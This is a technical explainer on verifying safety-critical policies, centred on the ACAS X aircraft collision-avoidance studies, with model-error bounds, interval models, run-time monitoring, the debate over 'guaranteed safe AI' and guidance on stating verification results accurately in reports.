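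## One policy checked both ways: the aircraft system ACAS X

Researchers have applied both kinds of verification to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, even though TCAS had issued instructions to both. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X issues an advisory to the pilot, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". These advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (near-collisions), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

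The policy is a table of scores, one for each advisory in each state. The designers modelled an encounter as a decision process with a very large penalty for a near-collision and small penalties for alerts, because pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, to compute each score from the expected total penalty. Once a second in flight, the system interpolates between the scores in the nearest table entries and issues the advisory with the best result.

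The main probabilistic study and the main worst-case study examined different versions of this table. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, calculated probabilities for an early published version, because they did not have access to the current one. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, compared a later version, run 13, with worst-case safety conditions.

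### The probability of a near-collision

In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, two aircraft will pass through the same point on the map in 40 seconds. The state consists of their height difference, their two climb rates, the last advisory and whether the pilot is following it. A pilot starts to follow a new advisory with probability 1/6 each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. For a strengthened advisory, the probability is 1/5 and the average delay is four seconds. Until the pilot responds, the aircraft's climb rate drifts at random. The intruder's climb rate drifts at random throughout, and its change each second has a standard deviation of 180 feet per minute.

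To make the model finite, the team put heights and climb rates on a grid. When a next state fell between grid points, they divided its probability among the neighbouring points, giving closer points more. The original grid has about 4.8 million states. Because the model counts down from 40 seconds, value iteration finishes after 40 updates and needs no stopping rule.

The first property was the probability of ever reaching a near-collision, `P=? [ F NMAC ]`. Its highest value over all starting states was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,450. The model contains only aircraft whose paths cross on the map, so this is not a rate per flight.

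Given that the pilot always responds at once, the highest probability of a near-collision was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸. Therefore, from the most dangerous start, at most about one near-collision in 30,000 involves a pilot who followed every advisory immediately. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou conclude that late or missing responses cause the vast majority of near-collisions.

The lower figure is a conditional probability, calculated in a model where pilots are usually slow, so it is not the risk to an aircraft whose pilot is always prompt. An encounter with no advisories meets the condition automatically, while one with an advisory that is later strengthened meets it with probability 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. The condition therefore gives more weight to encounters with few advisories. To find the risk with an always-prompt pilot, one would have to set the response probabilities to 1 and solve the model again.

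The tool also produced likely paths to a near-collision. In one, the pilot's aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute, while the intruder slowly descends. On these courses the climbing aircraft would pass well above the intruder, so no alert is needed. With 22 seconds left, the intruder starts to climb. Seven seconds later, ACAS X issues an advisory to descend and then strengthens it, and the pilot complies at once. But the intruder's climb rate begins to fall at the same moment, and the two aircraft end up 100 feet apart vertically.

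Other properties concerned the quality of the advice, such as the probability of reaching a state in which the system issues no advisory although the chance of a near-collision is above 10%. Reaching such a state is certain if the aircraft are flying level, less than 100 feet apart in height and within about 12 seconds of meeting. But the highest probability of getting into that situation from any starting point was only 0.3%. Another property was a "split" advisory, where an alert turns off and then comes back on. The rewards and penalties may encourage this, because turning an alert off earns a small reward and avoids the penalty for switching directly from "climb" to "descend".

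### The same table on finer grids

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou evaluated the original table on several grids and in a simulation that needed no grid. For these comparisons they averaged over starts chosen to make a collision likely:

| How they evaluated the original table | Average near-collision probability |
|---|---|
| Grid with heights 50 feet apart | 4.850 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Grid with heights 10 feet apart | 2.897 × 10⁻⁴ |
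| Simulation without a grid | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ |

All three rows use the same policy. The two model-checking results come from different finite models, and both lie outside the 95% interval from nearly 39 million simulated runs. The interval is Bayesian, meaning it has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a prior. The coarser grids overstated the risk in this case, but according to the paper, this isn't guaranteed.

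The grid also affected which table looked better. The team generated a new table that beat the original on every measure on the 50-foot grid. On the 10-foot grid, the new table still had fewer near-collisions but issued slightly more alerts. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore recommend using simulation for the final comparison between tables. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) similarly computed probabilities for every state of a Markov chain and then checked many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

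### Safe for every permitted acceleration

Jeannin and colleagues began by working out, independently of the table, when each advisory is safe. Suppose ACAS X advises a pilot in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot may comply in infinitely many ways, but must accelerate upwards at a minimum rate, usually a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate. Let v be the initial climb rate, u the advised one and a the minimum acceleration. The lowest path that complies has height

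h(t) = v·t + a·t²/2, until the climb rate reaches u

h(t) = u·t − (u − v)²/(2a), from then on

Every compliant path is at least as high as the lowest one, so if the lowest stays more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, they all do. From level flight, the lowest path gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe against a level intruder at the same height if the pilot responds at once and the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

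The team proved conditions of this kind in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proofs cover every acceleration the advisory permits. They also allow for a delay before the pilot responds, during which the aircraft may accelerate up or down within a limit.

In this study, an advisory is "safe" if following it forever prevents every near-collision. It is "safeable" if it is safe or later advisories can still make the encounter safe. The weaker condition is closer to how ACAS X works, because the system often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary.

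The team then checked the advisories stored in the table, which has 648 billion grid points. The check took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. A grid point was a counterexample if its advisory failed the condition but another available advisory would have met it. The ranges below cover 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration limits.

| | "Safe" condition | "Safeable" condition |
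|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | about 196 billion (no earlier advisory) | 648 billion |
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 31.6 to 898.7 million |
| Points where no advisory met the condition | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The largest safeable count is about 0.14% of the grid points. This percentage is not the probability of danger, because the grid points are unevenly spaced and some encounters are far more common than others.

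A smaller count doesn't necessarily mean better advice either. With the tightest acceleration limits, increasing the pilot's delay from zero to five seconds cut the number of safeable counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million, even though a slower response doesn't make an encounter safer. A state counts as a safeable counterexample only if it has a provably safe alternative, and Jeannin and colleagues believe that fewer states have one when the pilot responds late.

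### Why a counterexample may be harmless

The conditions are sufficient for safety, but Jeannin and colleagues did not prove them necessary. For example, the "safe" condition rejects some advisories that would cause a near-collision only if the aircraft accelerated upwards infinitely fast. The "safeable" condition requires a single follow-up advisory that works for every way the pilot might first respond, whereas ACAS X can choose the follow-up after the pilot has responded.

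Many of the "safe" counterexamples also arise because the system deliberately delays a disruptive alert that might prove unnecessary. In tests of the full system, later advisories resolved many of these encounters. Other counterexamples depend on a pilot accelerating in the wrong direction at up to half the acceleration of gravity during the delay, which may be unrealistic.

Some did reveal faults. In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither changes course, they pass safely in 20 seconds. The table's advisory is "do not climb", but a pilot who levels off and receives no further advisory ends up in a near-collision. The developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were changing it.

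### Why the authors call it a test

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison with the table a thorough test, "but not a verification". They proved that advisories meeting their conditions are safe in the model, but they checked the table only at its grid points, and an aircraft in flight is almost always between grid points.

Interpolation can produce advice that appears at none of the neighbouring points. Suppose "climb" scores 10, "level off" 8 and "descend" 0 at one grid point, and the scores are 0, 8 and 10 at the next. The system chooses the action with the highest score, so it advises "climb" at the first point and "descend" at the second. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" both score 5 and "level off" scores 8, so the system advises "level off". The check hasn't covered that advice, even if "climb" and "descend" are safe where the table recommends them.

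The aircraft's position and speed are continuous, unlike the states of a finite decision process, so even 648 billion queries leave some states untested. The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, although real sensors have errors.

### What each study left out

| | Von Essen and Giannakopoulou | Jeannin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Responds after a random delay | Responds within a fixed delay, with any permitted acceleration |
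| Intruder | Climb rate drifts at random | Climb rate never changes |
| Motion | On a grid | Continuous |
| Result | A probability for each start | A guarantee wherever an advisory meets the condition |

The worst-case proof assumes the intruder's vertical speed is constant, so it doesn't cover the example near-collision from the probabilistic study, which happened because the intruder changed its climb rate twice. It also doesn't cover pilots who respond very late, whom the probabilistic study found to be the main problem. The longest pilot delay in the comparison with the table was five seconds. In the probabilistic model, about a third of responses to an unchanged first advisory take longer than that, since (5/6)⁶ is about 0.33.

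The probabilistic result doesn't imply the worst-case one either. A low average risk doesn't show that an advisory is safe for every permitted acceleration, and a calculation on a grid doesn't cover continuous motion. Jeannin and colleagues add that the probabilistic study used a model based on the one used to generate the table, so it shared many of the same assumptions. Their own model was independent, and their safety conditions can be reused for new versions of ACAS X, while the probabilities have to be recalculated for each version.

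The model's random intruder is another weakness. A pilot who accelerates at a quarter of gravity changes the climb rate by 1,500 feet per minute in about three seconds. Under the model's random drift, the probability of a rise that large in three seconds is below one in a million, even though the manoeuvre is ordinary. Assuming a fixed climb rate excludes the manoeuvre altogether, so both studies could miss the danger it poses.

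### An intruder that can manoeuvre

*Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) allows both aircraft to accelerate. Its method calculates the range of heights each aircraft could reach at each moment. An encounter is safe if the two ranges are more than 100 feet apart whenever the aircraft could be close horizontally. The paper applies the method to encounters in which both aircraft use ACAS X and receive coordinated advice.

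Researchers found 29,295 safeable counterexamples among 589,560 grid points. When they simulated these with the full system, 3,301, or about one in nine, ended in a near-collision. In all 3,301, the aircraft were closing slowly, at 10 to 200 feet per second horizontally, so they stayed close for a long time. This pattern pointed to a flaw in the system's assumptions about how long aircraft remain close. The developers then set out to correct it.

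*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration any number of times, up to a limit c, and the pilot must choose an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do. The paper proves that the pilot can win by accelerating at a + c, where a is the minimum acceleration from before. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at its limit, the pilot's aircraft still accelerates relative to it at a or more. The pilot's aircraft must therefore be able to accelerate at a + c, which makes it more manoeuvrable than the intruder.

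Cleaveland and colleagues assume less about the intruder, but they prove only that the pilot has a safe choice, whereas Jeannin and colleagues proved that every compliant acceleration is safe when the advisory meets their condition. Suppose a and c are both a quarter of gravity. A pilot who accelerates upwards at the minimum rate complies with the advisory, but if the intruder does the same, the aircraft end up no further apart than if neither had accelerated. To follow the winning strategy, the pilot would have to accelerate at half of gravity.

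### Neural networks in place of the table

The full table takes a lot of memory, and a neural network trained to imitate it can need about 1,000 times less. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates upper bounds on the near-collision probability for networks loosely modelled on ACAS X. Its method also covers the states between grid points.

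They divided the continuous range of heights and climb rates into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool found every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it. The calculation then assumed the worst of these advisories. It also assumed that each random outcome would lead to the worst cell it could reach. With p(i) for the probability of outcome i, the bound for a cell is

x(cell) = max over possible advisories of Σ p(i) · (largest x among the cells that outcome i can reach)

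The maximums account for uncertainty about the exact position and the network's advice, but large cells make the bound too pessimistic. In a simplified version with a fixed climb rate for the intruder, the first bound was 1, which is uninformative. Splitting the cells where the uncertainty mattered most lowered it to 0.0268.

For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days. It proved that the probability of a near-collision is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, and below 0.0473 when both are in level flight. The bounds were close to estimates from simulations of the network and from a similar analysis of the table.

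These bounds are much higher than von Essen and Giannakopoulou's 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, but this doesn't show that networks are more dangerous than tables, because Katz and colleagues used a different policy and a harsher model, in which the aircraft accelerates against its advisory 20% of the time. Their figures are also upper bounds, so the true probabilities may be lower.

Katz and colleagues chose a probabilistic analysis because, with few limits on how the aircraft may move, some sequence of accelerations probably leads to a collision. A purely worst-case analysis would reject the whole system because of that sequence.

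Other studies check only the network's output. Li and colleagues tested their probability bounds on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. The bounds concern a single output, not a near-collision during an encounter. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how to make a network match the lookup table everywhere. A verification tool compares the two in every box of the input space, and a safety net corrects any remaining disagreement. The table is the specification, so a network that reproduces a dangerous "do not climb" advisory from the table passes the check.

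## When the model is only approximately right

Both main studies of ACAS X assumed an intruder that hardly manoeuvres, although real pilots do. Their results hold in their models. To get from "safe in the model" to "safe in use", a tester needs four further premises:

1. The real transition probabilities match the model's.
2. The model leaves out no state or transition that can lead to failure.
3. The property captures the harm that people want to avoid.
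4. The deployed policy sees the same states, and carries out the same actions, as the policy that the tester queried.

No proof about the model can establish these, because they are claims about the world.

### How each premise can fail

Probabilities can change after they are measured. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. If deploying such vehicles leads human drivers to get used to them and drive more aggressively around them, that record no longer predicts the failure rate. A tester can prepare for this by proving the requirement for a range of probabilities and by measuring again after deployment.

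A modeller can also miss an outcome altogether. Suppose the long route crosses a stream that floods in spring, and the modeller only walked it in summer. The model then contains no path from A to F under *long*, although the real route has one. The usual remedy is to include every outcome that nobody can rule out and accept a more pessimistic result.

The two-route model counts only a fall as a failure. A walker who sprains an ankle on the ledge and has to try again counts as safe, and so does one who is still in A after nightfall. This kind of mistake doesn't show up in the equations, so people who know the hazard have to review the definition of failure. It also helps to define failure more broadly than the harm itself, as the ACAS X studies did by counting near misses as well as collisions.

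Finally, the deployed policy may choose *step* but carry out a different action. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a fault model, which lists what may happen in place of each chosen action and how often. An action may, for instance, fail to execute or execute twice. If the walker on the ledge chooses *step* but rushes by accident 5% of the time, the chance of a fall on each attempt is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0145. The failure probability is then about 1.46%, still within the requirement.

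The deployed program may even differ from the verified one, for example because the network has been updated or compressed. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, that people who receive a proof from someone else need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the network's file is the same, but not that the sensors still report the right state.

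### How far a small error can spread

Suppose the model has the right states but slightly wrong probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. If *step* really led to a fall with probability 0.03 instead of 0.01, and to G with 0.96 instead of 0.98, the distance would be 0.02.

Let P be the model's induced chain, Q the real one, and e the largest distance between them in any state. Let x(s, n) be the probability of failing within n steps from s in the model, and y(s, n) the real probability. In any state that isn't already a failure,

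x(s, n) − y(s, n) = Σ (P(s, s′) − Q(s, s′)) · x(s′, n−1) + Σ Q(s, s′) · (x(s′, n−1) − y(s′, n−1))

The first sum is the effect of one wrong step. At most e of the probability moves from some next states to others, and x always lies between 0 and 1, so this sum can't exceed e in size. The second sum averages the errors that remain with n − 1 steps to go. The error is 0 with no steps to go, and each step adds at most e, so the n-step failure probability is off by at most n · e.

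If the per-step error e is 0.001, a ten-step failure probability is off by at most 0.01. The bound also covers a transition missing from the model, as long as e includes its probability.

Coupling the model with reality, so that both make the same move with probability at least 1 − e at every step, gives a slightly sharper bound. The two then agree for n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ, so the error is at most 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that this bound holds for every property that depends only on the first n steps, and that no smaller bound holds in general. For requirements in PCTL, *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) also derives an error bound that grows linearly with the number of steps.

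These results need a careful definition of "close" when the two models have different states, for instance because one merges states of the other. Bian and Abate show that under a simpler definition from earlier work, the error in a failure probability can reach 1 in two steps, however small the difference per step.

### Why the bound needs a step limit

Suppose that in the model a machine in its resting state stays there for ever, but in reality it fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per step. The distance e between model and reality is then only 10⁻⁶. Within 1,000 steps, the machine fails with probability about 0.001, which is within the bound. After about 693,000 steps, or eight days at one step per second, it is more likely than not to have failed. With no step limit, it fails with probability 1, while the model gives 0. A smaller failure probability only delays this, so a positive e, however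 small, guarantees nothing about whether an event ever happens.

The goal in the two-route example is a resting state of this kind. If each step at G had a 10⁻⁶ probability of moving to F, the failure probability from A would be 1 instead of 1/99. This doesn't matter if the trip ends at G, but it matters a great deal if G is a hut where the walker lives, on a slope that slides once in a million hours.

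If runs do end, the error can be bounded without a step limit. The derivation adds e for each step before the run ends and nothing afterwards, so the error is at most e times the expected number of steps in the model. The tested policy takes 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01, steps on average, and its failure probability of 1/99 is about 0.0099 below the limit. The policy therefore meets the requirement whatever form the errors take, as long as each step's distribution is off by no more than about 0.0049 and G and F really are final.

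This version is also far less pessimistic. With a distance of 0.02 on the ledge and a limit of 100 steps, n · e is 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability, and the sharper formula gives 0.87. The actual difference is about 0.02. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) reports the same weakness for processes in continuous time. Bounds of this type tend to 1 as the time limit grows because they don't account for the many runs that have already reached the goal and can't go wrong any more.

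### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A general bound allows for any error. A tester who knows which probabilities are uncertain can do better by including that uncertainty in the model. In the two-route example, the uncertain probability is the chance of a fall on each *step*. If it is 0.03, as it is for a walker whom the second hiker nudges, the policy fails its requirement. With the chance of staying on the ledge fixed at 0.01, the policy meets the requirement as long as the chance of a fall is at most 0.0198.

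An interval decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities. The failure probability then depends on which values within the ranges are the real ones, so the tester calculates the worst case over all of them. Suppose *step* leads to F with a probability between 0.005 and 0.015, back to B with a probability in the same range, and otherwise to G. The calculation goes like this:

1. Give each next state its lowest permitted probability: 0.005 for F, 0.005 for B and 0.97 for G. This leaves 0.02 to distribute.
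2. Give as much as possible of the remainder to the next state with the highest failure probability. F takes 0.01 and reaches its upper limit of 0.015.
3. Continue with the next worst state. B takes the last 0.01 and also reaches 0.015.

The equation for the ledge becomes x = 0.015 + 0.015x, so x is about 1.52%. The policy meets the requirement for every combination of values in the ranges. In a larger model, robust value iteration distributes probability this way in every state at every update.

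Interval models are one kind of robust decision process, a wider class in which any set of possible distributions can be specified for each action. The usual calculation picks the worst distribution separately in each state, which can be too pessimistic. For example, if the same wind makes one ledge safer and another more dangerous, the calculation may still assume the worst case for both ledges at once.

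Probability ranges don't automatically add a transition that the modeller left out. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses interval models in which each transition has either a range that starts above 0 or a probability of exactly 0. If the modeller forgot the flood on the long route, its probability stays at 0 in every version of the model that the calculation considers.

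### Learning the ranges from data

The ranges often come from observation. If 100 of 10,000 recorded steps on a real ledge ended in a fall, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of a fall runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. With the chance of staying on the ledge still at 0.01, the failure probability is at most about 1.23%. This bound follows with certainty from the range, but the range is right only with 95% confidence, so the bound is too. If several ranges come from data, the permitted chance of error has to cover all of them together.

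Data can bound the probability of a transition missing from the model, but can't show that it is zero. If 10,000 tries of *long* produced no fall, the probability of a fall could still be as high as about 0.0003 per try, at 95% confidence. The guarantee then weakens from "never falls" to "falls on at most about one trip in 3,000", which is still well within the 2% requirement.

Some methods learn the whole model, including its states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, start from a policy that works in an unknown, continuous environment. From the policy's interactions they learn a small discrete model together with a simplified copy of the policy, and a model checker can then verify the copy. They also estimate how far the learned rewards and transitions differ from the real ones at each step, and bound the resulting difference in behaviour by

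(reward error + γ · transition error) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later events count for less. At γ = 0.99, the denominator multiplies the error per step by 100, so discounting has the same role as the step limit above.

The bound is an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. For two particular states that the learned model has merged, the bound grows as the policy visits them less often. This is a weakness for safety, since failures often begin in rare states where the learner has seen little. The guarantee also applies to the simplified copy of the policy, not the original, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to deploy the copy.

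### Turning a continuous problem into a finite one

Even a modeller who knows the physics perfectly has to approximate if positions and speeds are continuous. The ACAS X grids did this by rounding, and the probabilities could be too high or too low. Bacci and Parker's methods guarantee that the error is in only one direction.

Their 2020 algorithm takes a neural network (for example, one that balances a pole), equations for the pole's motion, and a fault model. It divides the possible angles and speeds into boxes, then splits each box into parts within which the network provably chooses the same action. For each part, it calculates a new box containing every state the pole could reach next. A box counts as a failure if it contains any failure state.

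The boxes become the states of a finite decision process. The real pole could be anywhere in a box, so the process leaves the choice between the box's parts open, and the model checker computes the maximum probability of failing within k steps over all such choices. Bacci and Parker prove that this maximum is at least the true probability for every starting point in the box. If the bound is too high to be useful, the algorithm divides the boxes further.

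The 2022 paper extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The chance of each action can vary within a box, so each transition between boxes gets a range of probabilities, which makes the model an interval decision process. A range could arise in the same way in the two-route example. If the chance of a fall rose smoothly from 0.005 at the inner side of the ledge to 0.015 at the edge, a single state for the whole ledge would need that range, and the bound would be 1.52%.

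The boxes cover every error from dividing up the space, but not errors in the equations of motion, which both papers take as known. If the real pole is heavier than the one in the equations, the next box may not contain the state the pole actually reaches, and the proof no longer applies. The 2022 paper also leaves out noise in the agent's perception and in the environment's response.

### When "never" is the wrong claim

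The effect of a model error on a probability bound depends on the error's size, not its kind, but only a transition missing from the model can make a worst-case claim over random outcomes false. Someone who is sure which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are should therefore prefer the worst-case claim. The probability bound is better for someone who can't list every outcome but is confident that the unlisted ones are rare, with an allowance of e per step for whatever the model leaves out.

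For physical systems, the second position is usually more honest. A modeller who included every outcome physics permits would have to add a fall to almost every action, and hardly any claim of "never" would hold. Such claims are more plausible where people have built the environment to fit the model. If a locked gate closes off the ledge, the claim that "the walker never reaches B" depends on that one gate, which someone can inspect.

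### Watching the assumptions while the policy runs

Conformance testing, which compares real frequencies with the model's, can find errors before deployment, but small errors take many runs to find. Bian and Abate prove that someone who sees a single run and guesses which of two equally likely models produced it is right with probability at most one half plus half the distance between the models over that run. If the chance of falling on the ledge is 0.01 in one model and 0.03 in the other, a guess based on one trip is right at most 51% of the time. To rule out a leak of 10⁻⁶ per step at 95% confidence, a tester would have to watch about three million steps without a failure.

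The alternative is to keep checking after deployment. A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model permits, and switches to a simpler, more cautious policy if the two don't match. A transition that the model rules out can trigger the alarm the first time it occurs, but a wrong probability takes longer to detect. Suppose a monitor raises the alarm if at least eight of 300 attempts at the ledge end in a fall, where the model predicts about three. It will raise a false alarm in about 1% of such batches. If the real chance of a fall is 0.03, it will detect the error in about two batches out of three, after at least eight walkers have fallen. Monitors therefore work best on harmless signs of trouble, such as stumbles or unexpected sensor readings.

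The cautious policy also needs a state from which it can still succeed. On the ledge it's too late, so the monitor has to intervene in A and send the walker the long way. Nora Ammann describes a general design of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier checks only that, for the next couple of steps, the main controller will keep the system in states from which a proven backup controller could recover. This replaces a long-horizon proof about a complicated controller with a short-horizon one, which also keeps n · e small. The backup controller still needs its own proof, which also depends on the model.

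### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use arguments of this form for advanced AI. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model. They argue that testing alone can't support strong claims. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

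They accept that the world model may be wrong and use the bound derived above to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Using the bound also requires a value for ε, and nobody has a method of measuring ε for a world that includes people and economies.

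Critics doubt that a useful world model is possible at all. One critic objected to a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make a dangerous virus, arguing that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

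Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies that the model doesn't have to be precise, only sound. It can show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For the virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, it can't infect anyone, and no simulation of a body is necessary. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answers in the comments that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board. That is much easier to prove, but it leaves the board, instead of the verifier, with the hard problem of determining which sequences are safe.

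Agustín Martínez Suñé disputes a different part of the criticism, that the approach promises a failure rate of zero. The specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, as the 2% requirement does. This is correct, and it answers the objection that nothing in the physical world is certain, but not the objection that nobody can calculate the probability.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be precise enough to prove anything useful. He likes run-time monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. When a proof depends on a model, the operator has a reason to monitor whether the model's assumptions hold, and the model specifies what to monitor. His remark does count against the word "guaranteed", which can make readers forget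 that the proof depends on the model.

Whether sound models can be precise enough depends on the domain. For the simplified ACAS X network, smaller cells turned a useless bound into an informative one, but Vinzent and colleagues' bounds for the truck stayed too wide to be useful. Both are small models with known rules. Nobody has produced a comparable bound for an AI that talks to people, and Ammann doesn't expect one. She considers natural language too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems. Limiting the approach in this way answers much of the criticism, but it also excludes the chatbots whose failures Dalrymple and colleagues used to argue for it.

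The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. Its original aim was to demonstrate AI systems that control physical processes under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

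ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, instead lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. First-round projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists active theoretical work on stochastic models and on certificates. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

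ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly, not because it found world models infeasible. The change therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it postpones the experiment that would have tested it on a larger scale. Software is an easier place to start because a verifier can work on the program itself instead of a description of nature. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs covered the software's behaviour, not the helicopter's flight.

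## How to state the result in a report

A report of a policy's test result should name everything the result depends on, because readers may otherwise think it proves more than it does. For example, someone who reads that a helicopter's software was formally verified may conclude that the helicopter is safe to fly. The table lists nine such items for the exact result on the two-route policy.

| Item | Two-route example | What a reader may wrongly infer without it |
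|---|---|---|
| Policy version | The fixed policy that takes *short* in A and *step* in B | The result also covers a retrained policy, or one that sometimes acts at random |
| Model and its source | The four-state model, with probabilities invented for illustration | The number describes a real ledge |
| Property and horizon | A fall at any time during one trip | The number covers a whole season of trips |
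| Start states | A | The result holds from every start |
| Averages and worst cases | Average over random outcomes, with no choices left open | No single trip can end in a fall |
| Method | Exact solution of two equations | The number is an estimate from sampled runs |
| Numerical tolerance or confidence level | Neither, because 1/99 is exact | A rounded or sampled figure is exact |
| Share of decisions checked | Two of two | The tester looked at every decision, even if they looked at only a few |
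| What nobody checked | Whether a real ledge has these probabilities, and injuries other than falls | Someone checked everything that the report doesn't mention |

Averages over several starts or tasks need particular care. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a draft US guideline on evaluating language models, points out that an accuracy figure can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks in each run. Similarly, "falls in 10% of tests" could describe a policy that always falls from one start in ten, or one that falls a tenth of the time from every start. An operator can prevent the first policy's falls by avoiding the starts it falls from, but this wouldn't help with the second.

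The share of decisions checked is a poor measure of how much a tester has proved. One query out of two was enough to prove that the two-route policy meets its 2% limit, while a tester who has queried 99% of a larger policy's decisions may have missed the one that determines whether it meets its limit. A report should therefore give the share next to the bounds on the failure probability, which already allow for every decision the tester didn't query.

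### Five correct sentences and five overstatements

Each method supports a different sentence about the two-route example, and each has an overstatement that is easy to write by accident.

| Method | Correct sentence | Tempting overstatement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation | "In the two-route model, a trip from A under the tested policy ends in a fall with probability 1/99." | "The policy doesn't fall." | From a low probability to never |
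| One query | "In the two-route model, any policy that always takes *step* on the ledge, as the tested policy does, falls from A with probability at most 1/99. We did not query the policy in A." | "The policy takes the safest action in every state." | From a sample to all cases |
| 299 clean runs | "The policy did not fall in 299 independent simulated runs from A, a number we chose in advance. At 95% confidence, its failure probability from A in the model is below 1%." | "There is a 95% probability that the policy is safe." | From confidence to a probability of safety |
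| Every-path check | "In the two-route model, no run from A ends in a fall if the policy takes *long* there." | "A policy that takes *long* never falls." | From one start to every start |
| Interval model | "If each *step* leads to a fall with a probability between 0.5% and 1.5%, and back to the ledge with a probability in the same range, the tested policy falls from A with probability at most 1.53%." | "At most 1.53% of walkers will fall from the real ledge." | From the model to the world |

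The overstatement about one query is false even in the model, because the tested policy takes *short* in A although *long* carries no risk. The overstatement about every path is false for a policy that takes *long* in A and *rush* on the ledge, because a walker who starts on the ledge falls 10% of the time.

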